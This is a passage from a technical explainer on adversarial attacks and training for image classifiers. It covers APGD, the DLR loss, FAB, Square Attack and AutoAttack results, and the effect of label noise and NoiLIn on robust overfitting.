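APGD (Auto-PGD) begins each iteration with an ordinary PGD step from the current image $x^k$ to a trial image $z^{k+1}$:

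$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta^k \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla f(x^k)\right)\right)$$

Here f is the loss that the attack raises, $\eta^k$ is the current step size and Π is the same projection as before. APGD then blends this step with the previous move, a technique called momentum:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + (1-\alpha)(x^k - x^{k-1})\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.75$$

Suppose that the last iteration moved a pixel value from 124 to 126. The step size is now 4 and the gradient is negative, so the trial value is 122. The new value is 126 − 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 123.5. The earlier upward move makes the drop slightly smaller, which steadies the search while the steps are long.

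The first steps are very long indeed. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is 16/255 at the usual budget and spans the whole permitted range of a pixel value. A fixed step of this length makes a weak attack on most adversarially trained models, but APGD uses it only to explore. It reconsiders the step size at checkpoints, which come after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the iterations. At each checkpoint, it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

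- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In a run of 100 iterations, at least 17 of the first 22 must raise it for the step to stay at 2ε.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The test for a new highest loss catches cycles. Suppose the loss rises by 1 in each of three iterations, falls by 3 in the next, and keeps repeating this pattern. Three quarters of the iterations raise the loss, so the 75% rule leaves the step size unchanged, even though the search is making no progress.

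Whenever APGD halves the step, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Shorter steps explore a smaller area, so it makes sense to start them from the best image found. If APGD halves the step at all eight checkpoints, the step shrinks from 16/255 to about 0.06/255.

APGD's checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, so this total has to be set in advance. Croce and Hein tested its effect on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, and APGD with totals between 25 and 1,000. The fixed-step runs levelled off, and APGD reached a higher cross-entropy than they did for every total. With a larger total, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the exploratory phase lasted longer.

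They also ran APGD on the 43 models from their comparison of the cross-entropy and margin losses. The table gives average robust accuracy. For fixed-step PGD, it again shows the variant that was most often the strongest. DLR is the rescaled margin loss, used here in its untargeted form.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss (CW) | 50.42% | 49.46% |
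| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss affects average robust accuracy more than the step rule does. Replacing the cross-entropy lowers it by four or five points, compared with one or two for the better step rule.

With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six fixed-step variants on 32 of the 43 models. The exceptions were mostly models on which a fixed step of 2ε works best, such as the 2019 defence by Zhang and Wang. APGD, which shortens its steps, left that model with 62.03% accuracy, almost five points more than the 2ε step did. APGD-T, which also changes the loss and targets particular classes, had a far greater effect and reduced the accuracy to 37.29%.

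### The DLR loss

The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{-m(x, y)}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here m is the logit margin, and $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3$ are the classes in descending order of logit. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the model's prediction matches the label, and positive when it doesn't.

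The cat photograph had logits of 4.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 0.5 for frog. Its margin loss is −1.0, and its DLR is −1.0/3.5, or about −0.29. Here is what happens to the three losses when all the logits change together:

| | Original logits | All multiplied by 10 | All increased by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, frog | 4.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 40, 30, 5 | 14.0, 13.0, 10.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.34 | 0.00005 | 0.34 |
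| Margin loss | −1.0 | −10 | −1.0 |
| DLR | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

Neither change affects the model's decisions or DLR. Enormous logits therefore can't make an attack that uses DLR miss adversarial examples, as they can with cross-entropy.

The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. For a correctly classified image, differentiating the ratio gives

$$\nabla \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}\left[\left(\nabla z_{\pi_2} - \nabla z_y\right) + r\left(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_{\pi_3}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{z_y - z_{\pi_2}}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}$$

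The first bracketed difference is the gradient of the margin loss. The second lowers the third class's logit relative to the labelled class's, with a weight r that is 0.29 for the cat and shrinks to zero as the dog logit approaches the cat logit. If raising a pixel increases the cat logit by 0.02, the dog logit by 0.03 and the frog logit by 0.20, the margin loss has a gradient of 0.01 there, so CW-20 raises the pixel. The square bracket in the DLR gradient is 0.01 − 0.29 × 0.18, or about −0.04, so an attack using the DLR loss lowers the pixel.

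This extra pull may be why DLR is often slightly weaker than the plain margin loss on ordinary adversarially trained models. One such model, by Rice and colleagues, had 55.07% accuracy under APGD with the margin loss and 55.72% with DLR. DLR gives a lower average accuracy because the margin loss does very badly on a few models. On one of these, trained with Wang and Zhang's 2019 bilateral adversarial training defence, accuracy was about 64% with the margin loss and 37% with DLR. When Croce and Hein took the best search for each loss, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

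### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack such as CW-20 accepts any wrong answer, but it may keep chasing dog when frog would be easier to reach. A targeted attack fixes one wrong class t for the whole run and is then repeated for other targets. For this, AutoAttack uses a modified loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)/2}$$

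The new denominator prevents a zero gradient when the target is the third-ranked class. If the target is frog, which ranks third for the cat image, the original denominator would give a loss of −(4.0 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = −1. The loss would stay at −1 for as long as cat ranked first and frog third, so its gradient would be zero. The new denominator replaces the third logit with the average of the third and fourth. If the fourth logit is −1.0, the loss is −3.5/4.25, or −0.82, and it rises as frog's logit gets closer to cat's.

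APGD-T runs this attack against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. Each CIFAR-10 image has only nine wrong classes, so the attack tries them all. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it leaves out 90 of the 99 wrong classes.

Croce and Hein compared the targeted attack APGD-T with five restarts of the untargeted version. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave lower accuracy for 35 of 36 models. The accuracy of the standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 46.03% under the untargeted attack and 44.28% under the targeted one. The largest drop was from 48.41% to 35.93%. The targeted attack used more iterations per image (900 against 500), but extra restarts usually reduce accuracy very little, so the additional computation is unlikely to account for drops of several points. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger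 more often.

The drawback of targeting is that it takes nine runs. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* presented an untargeted attack that comes close to the targeted scores. It uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR for the main search. The best variant, A+, also takes a few early steps that push the image away from the model's tenth-ranked class, and stops doing this once the choice of that class stabilizes. Using DLR first and then cross-entropy was consistently weaker.

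The table shows robust accuracy for four networks with the same architecture (WideResNet-28-10), each trained on a different dataset. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals.

| Dataset | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, untargeted DLR | Variant A+ | APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
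| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, A+ took 275 seconds and APGD-T took 1,938. The relative difference was smaller when Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attack five restarts. On one network tested this way, A+ took 6,340 seconds and APGD-T took 11,163.

On all twelve networks in the study, A+ came within 0.7 points of APGD-T but never beat it, which makes A+ a good choice for frequent checks during development. However, all twelve were robust models of the usual kind, so the results don't show whether A+ would come as close to APGD-T on defences that mask their gradients, where targeting made the largest difference in 2020.

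### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, like the original Carlini–Wagner attack, instead of searching within a fixed budget. The image counts as broken if that perturbation is within ε. At each iteration, FAB uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, then computes the smallest change that reaches it. The estimate of distance in the previous section, margin divided by gradient, uses the same approximation.

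The untargeted form of FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every iteration, which takes too much computation with 100 or 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses the targeted form, FAB-T, which uses only the boundary between the labelled class and one target class. On CIFAR-10, where both forms are practical, FAB-T gave the lower score for 29 of the 32 models on which Croce and Hein compared them.

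Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, runs the model on the result and keeps the change if it improves the attack's loss. It begins with large squares and moves to smaller ones on a fixed schedule. Each trial is one query to the model, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 of them. An outsider who could submit images and see the class scores could run the same attack, so AutoAttack is not purely a white-box test.

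On standard CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack is the weakest of the four parts. The standard adversarially trained model scored 53.10% under it, nearly nine points above its score under APGD-T. But Square Attack was the strongest part on all nine MNIST models, and it can find adversarial examples even when a defence makes gradients useless. One such defence, k-winners-take-all (Xiao et al., 2020), makes the network's output jump abruptly as the pixels change. FAB-T found no adversarial examples for it, leaving accuracy at the clean level of 79.28%. APGD-T reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

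### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack parameter-free because they fixed its parameters once, for all models and datasets, so users don't tune them. These parameters include the momentum weight of 0.75, the starting step of 2ε, the checkpoints and the sizes of the squares. Fixing them prevents a researcher from accidentally weakening the test with a poor step size, and two laboratories that use AutoAttack on the same model should get nearly the same score. The user still chooses the perturbation budget, the norm and the test images.

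The fixed settings also determine how much computation AutoAttack needs. APGD-CE has one run of 100 iterations, and APGD-T and FAB-T each have nine runs of 100 iterations. AutoAttack therefore uses up to 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 Square Attack queries per image, while PGD-20 uses 20 iterations.

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so the combined score can be lower than the score under any single attack. On ordinary adversarially trained models, the attacks mostly succeed on the same images. The standard model scored 44.28% under APGD-T alone and 44.04% under all four attacks. Combining the attacks lowered the score more for the model from bilateral adversarial training, from 29.10% under the strongest single attack to 26.93% under all four.

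Models with random elements need a different procedure, because they can give different answers for the same image on different runs. For these models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and used untargeted losses. They left out FAB, which stops so close to the boundary that a small random change can restore the right answer. The software now has two versions, described in an appendix to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026). The standard version runs the four attacks above, and the "rand" version, for randomised models, runs only APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with untargeted DLR. An "AutoAttack" score for a randomised model may therefore come from a test with no targeted attacks and no Square Attack.

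### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random elements, and 48 of them scored below their published robust accuracy. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The one exception scored 52.84% against a published 52.81%, but the published figure came from an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

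The table compares the standard adversarially trained model with four models whose robust accuracy collapsed. Adversarial interpolation training is a 2020 defence by Zhang and Xu, and the last row is the model from Pang and colleagues that was trained without adversarial examples. All figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is 0.031 for k-winners-take-all and 8/255 for the others.

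| Model | Published | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
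| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The published score for bilateral adversarial training was about 20 points higher than the one for standard adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it scored 17 points lower. Label smoothing, which some defences use in training, is one likely cause of such large drops.

Small drops are harder to interpret than large ones because some of the original papers tested on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models themselves. Either could explain a difference of a percentage point or less, but not a fall from 66.9% to 26.93%.

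No single part of AutoAttack was reliable on every model. Croce and Hein measured each part's worst failure as its largest gap to the best part on the same model:

| Part | Largest gap to the best part | Models scoring below their published figure |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 89 points | 21 of 49 |
| APGD-T | 12 points | 45 of 49 |
| FAB-T | 59 points | 39 of 49 |
| Square Attack | 70 points | 17 of 49 |

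The figure for Square Attack is too low. In additional results for less common budgets, a 2019 model by Pang and colleagues scored 88.55% under Square Attack and 0.01% under APGD-T.

APGD-T alone would have corrected most of the published scores, and on ordinary adversarially trained models it finds nearly all the adversarial examples that the full AutoAttack finds. The other three attacks are mainly a safeguard for models on which APGD-T misses too many. On k-winners-take-all, for example, APGD-T alone would have given a robust accuracy of 32% instead of the 18.5% found with all four attacks.

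Even 18.5% was too high for that model. Square Attack alone, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, lowered its robust accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. By contrast, AutoAttack's estimate for one MNIST model was at most 0.64 points too high. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, compared with a published score under attack of 96.38%, and the model came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%.

Croce and Hein also ran nine evaluations of randomised defences. All nine scores were below the published ones, seven by more than 10 points. One model's score fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

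### How large the gap is now

For a well-trained model on CIFAR-10, the gap between a cross-entropy attack and AutoAttack is usually a few points. The ResNet-18 baseline in *CARD* scored 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. Al-Najjar and Jelasity reported gaps between APGD with the cross-entropy loss and APGD-T of 3.0 points on CIFAR-10, 5.3 on CIFAR-100 and 6.2 on TinyImageNet. Plain PGD-20 would probably have left a wider gap, since it has fewer steps and a fixed step size. Because the gap varies, no constant correction can turn a PGD score into an AutoAttack score.

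Larger gaps appear in work on fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reports that its method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The two scores seem to come from separate training runs, because clean accuracy was 81.67% in the PGD results and 79.81% in the AutoAttack results. The difference of almost nine points therefore probably overstates the gap between the attacks.

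RS-FGSM, another method in the same comparison, scored 0.00% under PGD and 35.77% under AutoAttack at the same budget. AutoAttack is very unlikely to miss so many adversarial examples that PGD finds, so the two scores must come from different networks. One-step training can leave a network with no robustness to stronger attacks, as in the example from Gomes, and this evidently happened to RS-FGSM in the runs tested with PGD but not in those tested with AutoAttack.

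In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier by reinforcement learning, without adversarial training. The network guessed a class, got a reward if the guess was right, and made half of its guesses at random during training. Under 250 steps of PGD, it scored 55.77%, while the same architecture with ordinary training scored 5.00%. Under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, the reinforcement-learning network scored 16.71% and the ordinary one 15.42%, so the advantage shrank from about 51 points to 1.3.

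The two attacks apparently had different budgets, since the ordinary network did better under APGD than under PGD. The fall from 55.77% to 16.71% therefore doesn't measure what APGD adds, but comparing the two networks under the same attack is still fair. Zou and colleagues found a reason for the high PGD score. On the ordinary network, successive gradients during the attack pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). On the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity was low and at times around −0.2, so one step partly undid the last.

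The network trained by reinforcement learning had adversarial examples all along. Zou and colleagues used PGD to generate adversarial examples on the ordinary network, and the network trained by reinforcement learning classified 8.29% of them correctly.

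## What do wrong labels do to an adversarially trained model?

Wrong labels can lower or raise a model's robust accuracy. Accidental errors lower it, mostly late in training, when the model starts to memorise them. Errors that a researcher redraws at random on every pass can raise it, because the model has no fixed errors to memorise. In theory, label noise also limits how large the logit margin can grow, and pair flipping limits it far more than symmetric flipping.

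### Accidental errors

Zhu and colleagues started with a toy problem in which they placed 23 points from two classes on a plane and gave two of them the wrong label. A small network with ordinary training formed an island of the wrong class around each mislabelled point. With adversarial training, the islands shrank as the attack went from one PGD step to four, and then disappeared. Each correctly labelled point came with perturbed copies that carried the same label, so correct labels dominated the area around each mislabelled point.

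The same thing happened on CIFAR-10 with 20% and 40% symmetric noise. After 100 epochs (passes through the training set), a ResNet-18 with ordinary training reproduced the wrong labels about as reliably as the correct ones, while one with adversarial training reproduced far fewer of the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues also sampled random points close to the mislabelled images. The ordinary network's predictions at these points became confident after about 60 epochs, while the adversarially trained network's predictions stayed uncertain.

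A mislabelled image is therefore easy to attack in an adversarially trained model. Zhu and colleagues counted how many PGD steps it took to make the model's answer differ from the given label. The count is zero if the model already disagrees with the label. Mislabelled images needed fewer steps than correctly labelled ones, even with 40% pair flipping, where the training losses of the two groups overlapped. Unusual pictures, such as a deer against a confusing background, also have low counts, so a low count is a reason to check a label but doesn't prove it wrong.

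Adversarial training slows memorisation but doesn't prevent it. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes experiments in which networks memorised adversarial examples with completely random labels. Zhu and colleagues found that clean test accuracy was lower with more label noise, but they saw no obvious decline late in their 100-epoch runs.

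Wrong labels do more damage the longer the model trains. When a ResNet-18 is adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, its best checkpoint can reach about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack with clean labels, 46% with 20% symmetric noise and 44% with 40%. At the last checkpoint, these accuracies can be about 42%, 29% and 27%. Accuracy on unperturbed images at the last checkpoint can also fall, from about 86% with clean labels to 77% with 20% noise and 69% with 40%. Stopping early would avoid most of the loss of robustness at 20% noise, but only if the validation labels are accurate enough for choosing when to stop.

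### Does the attack itself create label noise?

Even with clean labels, robust accuracy in this example fell by about five points between the best and last checkpoints. This is robust overfitting, in which test robustness falls late in adversarial training while training robustness keeps rising. Dong, Liu and Shang (2022), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that label noise also causes robust overfitting when the dataset's labels are clean, because the attack introduces the noise.

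Adversarial training perturbs a photograph of a cat and keeps the label "cat". The usual perturbation budgets are small enough to preserve the true class, but the perturbed picture can still be more ambiguous than the original. Suppose the original is correctly described as 100% cat, and the perturbed version as 90% cat and 10% dog. The training label is still 100% cat. If every training image shifted by this much, the labels would be as inaccurate as if 10% of them were wrong.

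Dong and colleagues make this precise with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the cat, it is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels among N training images is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left\| P_{\text{assigned}} - P_{\text{true}} \right\|_{TV} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

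With an average distance of 0.1, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 9.4%.

The true probabilities for a perturbed image are hard to know. Dong and colleagues approximate them with the predictions of an adversarially trained model, and prove that the approximation is good under certain assumptions. However, an attack is designed to change a model's predictions, even if people may find the perturbed image no more ambiguous than the original. The argument therefore gives stronger support for a possible source of noise than for any estimate of how much noise there is.

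Their experiments give more direct support. They adversarially perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, with a budget of 16/255, and then ran ordinary training on this fixed set. The network clearly overfitted, but it did not when trained on the unperturbed images. Random Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at a radius of 80/255, so the direction of the perturbation matters. This fits the label-noise explanation, although adversarial and random perturbations differ in other ways too.

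In adversarial training itself, the overfitting was weaker when the perturbation budget was smaller or when an ensemble of models assigned higher probabilities to the training images' labels. When Dong and colleagues trained a fairly large network for far longer than usual, its robust test error rose, then started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Ordinary training often needs substantial label noise to produce this pattern, called double descent.

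Their remedy is to train a second model on softer labels derived from the first. They divide the first model's logits by a temperature T, convert them to probabilities, and mix these with the original label:

$$\text{new label} = \lambda \, \mathrm{softmax}(z/T) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{original label}$$

On CIFAR-10, their method set T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8 automatically, using validation data. Suppose the first model gives the attacked cat photograph the logits from the earlier example, 3.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and 0.4 for frog. Dividing these by 1.47 and applying softmax gives probabilities of 39%, 55% and 6%. Mixing in the original label, which was 100% cat, makes the new label 51% cat, 44% dog and 5% frog.

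| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Softer labels, fixed T = 2 and λ = 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| Softer labels, automatic T and λ | 49.05% | 48.80% |

The automatic settings nearly eliminated the overfitting, but not necessarily by correcting wrong labels. Softer labels also reduce how much a model can lower its training loss by becoming very confident about difficult images.

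### Hard images with correct labels

Two papers from 2026 place more emphasis on those difficult images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the model got them wrong during training, then tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, dropped at epoch 100. From then on, robust training accuracy rose on the hard images, while robust test accuracy fell rapidly. Accuracy on the easy images barely changed.

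This timing could be a coincidence, so Lee and colleagues also removed the hard images after epoch 100. Test accuracy improved in both ordinary and adversarial training, but more in adversarial training. They explain the difference with a simple two-class model in which a perturbation makes examples near the decision boundary much harder to fit but hardly affects those far away. Larger perturbation budgets therefore leave more images that the network can fit only by memorising their labels.

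In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for images that adversarially trained networks consistently fail to learn. They trained 60 models of each architecture, using ten random seeds for each of six training methods, and examined each model at its most robust checkpoint. All 60 ResNet-18 models misclassified the same 5,217 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

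The set shrinks as networks grow, so Lee and Chung attribute it to limited capacity rather than corrupted data. Some of the remaining 1,559 images could have wrong labels, but label errors can't explain why the smaller networks fail on thousands of others. In Lee and Chung's theoretical model, a network that cannot represent an image's useful features can fit a confident label only by memorising irrelevant noise in the image, and that noise eventually overwhelms what the network has learned from other images. An uncertain label removes most of the pressure to memorise the noise.

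On this account, a correct label can do the same harm as a wrong one if the network has no robust way to predict it. Wrong labels would then be one of several causes of robust overfitting, and the softer labels of Dong and colleagues could help with all of them.

### Flipping labels in one step at a time

If memorising fixed labels causes the overfitting, changing the labels during training might prevent it, and NoiLIn does this. Before designing the method, Zhang and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect each of the two steps of adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and symmetric label flipping.

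They first used wrong labels only in the inner step, which searches for the perturbation. The attack used a wrong label for between 5% and 50% of the images in each batch, while the outer step still trained on the correct labels. As this share rose, clean accuracy went up and robust accuracy under AutoAttack went down.

The cross-entropy gradient explains why. Suppose the cat photograph has the wrong label "dog". The attack tries to raise the loss for dog, so it follows

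$$0.715\,\nabla_x(z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}}) + 0.022\,\nabla_x(z_{\text{frog}} - z_{\text{dog}})$$

The first term dominates, and it increases the cat's lead over the dog. With the correct label, the main term has the opposite direction. At pixel A in the earlier example, a higher value raises the dog's score and lowers the cat's, so the attack raises the pixel with the correct label and lowers it with the wrong one. With the wrong label, the search therefore moves away from the nearest decision boundary and deeper into the region the model already classifies as cat.

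Zhang and colleagues measured the model's loss on 1,000 training images at every epoch. When the attack used wrong labels, the loss on the attacked images, computed against the correct labels, was almost the same as on the unaltered images. Flipping 30% of the labels in the inner step is therefore much like replacing 30% of the adversarial examples with unaltered images.

Wrong labels in the outer step had a different effect. The attack used the correct labels, so the adversarial examples were as strong as usual, but the model learned from wrong labels for up to 30% of them. Zhang and colleagues didn't use a higher rate because too much noise, especially early on, made training unstable or stopped it from working. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose with the noise rate, and robust overfitting was much weaker.

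Zhang and colleagues attribute this to greater variety in the training data. To test this, they followed 30 images over 120 epochs and found that the loss and the size of the weight gradient varied more with flipping than without it. But both quantities depend on the label, so flipping would make them vary more even if variety wasn't what helped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is only intuitive. Another possibility is that memorising a label is useful only if the label stays the same, and flipped labels rarely do.

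Using the same wrong label in both steps gave about the same results as flipping labels only in the outer step, or slightly better ones. Flipping the labels of different images in the two steps slightly reduced robustness. Some images then became near-natural training examples, which weakened the adversarial training, while others got wrong labels.

### How NoiLIn sets the noise rate

NoiLIn uses the same flipped labels in both steps and increases the noise when robustness starts to fall. With standard adversarial training, it works as follows:

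1. Start with a noise rate of 5%.
2. At the beginning of each epoch, flip a fresh random selection of labels at the current rate, and run adversarial training on the result.
3. After the epoch, measure robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD on 1,000 held-out images with unflipped labels.
4. Add up the accuracies for the latest 11 epochs and compare the total with that for the 11 epochs ending one epoch earlier.
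5. If the new total is lower, multiply the noise rate by 1.1, up to a maximum of 60%.

The two totals share ten of their 11 terms, so comparing them only shows whether robust accuracy is lower now than it was 11 epochs ago. At 10% per increase, the noise rate needs 27 increases to get from 5% to the maximum. For TRADES, Zhang and colleagues used smaller increases of 5% and a maximum of 40%.

NoiLIn flips a larger share of labels than DisturbLabel, an earlier method for ordinary training. DisturbLabel flips at most 20% of the labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training needs at least 40% flipped to counter robust overfitting.

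### Results with symmetric flipping

The table compares training methods with and without NoiLIn's label flipping on CIFAR-10. TRADES-AWP is a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training, which already prevents most robust overfitting.

| Network and method | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 81.97% | 84.76% | 48.09% | 43.30% |
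| ResNet-18, standard with NoiLIn | 82.97% | 83.86% | 48.74% | 47.93% |
| WideResNet-32-10, standard | 87.00% | 87.13% | 51.06% | 45.29% |
| WideResNet-32-10, standard with NoiLIn | 85.92% | 86.43% | 52.50% | 50.62% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 85.16% | 52.54% | 47.95% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with NoiLIn | 84.39% | 85.89% | 53.14% | 50.16% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES-AWP | 84.48% | 84.96% | 55.88% | 54.91% |
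| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES-AWP with NoiLIn | 86.69% | 87.13% | 56.12% | 55.89% |

On ResNet-18, NoiLIn raised robust accuracy by 4.63 points at the last checkpoint but only 0.65 points at the best one. Most of the benefit is therefore protection against late overfitting, which a researcher could also get by keeping the best checkpoint. The best-checkpoint scores, unlike the last-checkpoint scores, are slightly inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose the best ResNet-18 checkpoints by their AutoAttack accuracy on the test set.

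The pattern is similar on the larger networks, where the best checkpoint gains between 0.24 and 1.44 points. TRADES-AWP leaves little overfitting to prevent, and the main gain there is about two points of clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues got similar results without flipping labels by using temporal ensembling, which penalises a model for departing from an average of its own earlier predictions. On the WideResNet-32-10, it scored 52.21% at the best checkpoint and 50.32% at the last, within about 0.3 points of NoiLIn. Label smoothing on NoiLIn's schedule did less well on ResNet-18, ending at 45.23%, so softer targets alone don't explain NoiLIn's result.

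NoiLIn even helped when the training set already contained wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues permanently corrupted between 5% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 labels and then trained on them with NoiLIn. It outperformed standard adversarial training at every noise rate.

For symmetric flipping, the gains measured with a 100-step CW attack and with AutoAttack are roughly the same. On ResNet-18, the gain at the last checkpoint is 5.24 points under CW and 4.63 under AutoAttack. The results of the two attacks differ far more for pair flipping.

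### What noise does to the logit margin

A short calculation suggests why the type of flipping matters. Suppose that a model sees many similar cat images, and that a share $q_k$ of them carries label k. The average cross-entropy is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, and its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\left(-\sum_j q_j \log p_j\right) = p_k - q_k$$

Training pushes a class's logit up when the model's probability for that class is below the label's frequency, and down when it is above. The loss is lowest when the two match. With clean labels, the frequency of "cat" for cat images is 1, which softmax can approach but never reach, so training always pushes towards a larger margin. With a noise rate of 30%, training pushes the "cat" logit down once the model gives "cat" a probability above 70%.

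Softmax probabilities also determine the differences between logits, because $p_y/p_k = e^{z_y - z_k}$. The margin at the lowest loss is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the frequencies of the correct label and the most common wrong one. Symmetric flipping among C classes gives each wrong label a frequency of η/(C − 1), while pair flipping gives a single wrong label the full η:

$$m_{\text{symmetric}} = \ln\frac{(1-\eta)(C-1)}{\eta}, \qquad m_{\text{pair}} = \ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

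For ten classes, the margins are:

| Noise rate | Symmetric flipping | Pair flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.14 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 4.39 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 3.04 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 2.60 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.00 |

At a noise rate of 30%, both models give the correct class a probability of 70%. Under symmetric flipping, the next most likely class has a probability of 3.3%, so the margin is 3.04. Under pair flipping, the next most likely class has the remaining 30%, so the margin is 0.85. With ten classes, the two margins differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, at every noise rate.

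This idealised calculation assumes that the model fits the label frequencies exactly and treats all images of a class alike. Some images are harder for real networks to classify than others, and adversarial training keeps many margins small even without label noise. NoiLIn also changes the noise rate during training, so the model never settles on one set of frequencies. The calculation is even less suitable for accidental errors, because a network that memorises a permanent wrong label can give that label a large margin on that image.

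A small margin does not by itself mean that an image is easy to attack, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor shrinks the margin without changing how much the image must be altered before the model gets it wrong. But a small margin can interfere with an attack whose loss has a cut-off near zero, and Zhang and colleagues measured their smallest margins in the models trained with pair flipping.

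## Why did a CW attack report gains that AutoAttack did not confirm?

The CW attack showed large gains because it missed many adversarial examples that AutoAttack found on networks trained with pair flipping. It may have missed them because pair flipping makes it target one wrong class when another would be easier to reach. This is still a hypothesis, but it seems more likely than Zhang and colleagues' explanation, small logit margins, which does not fit the way the attack works.

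### What the two attacks found

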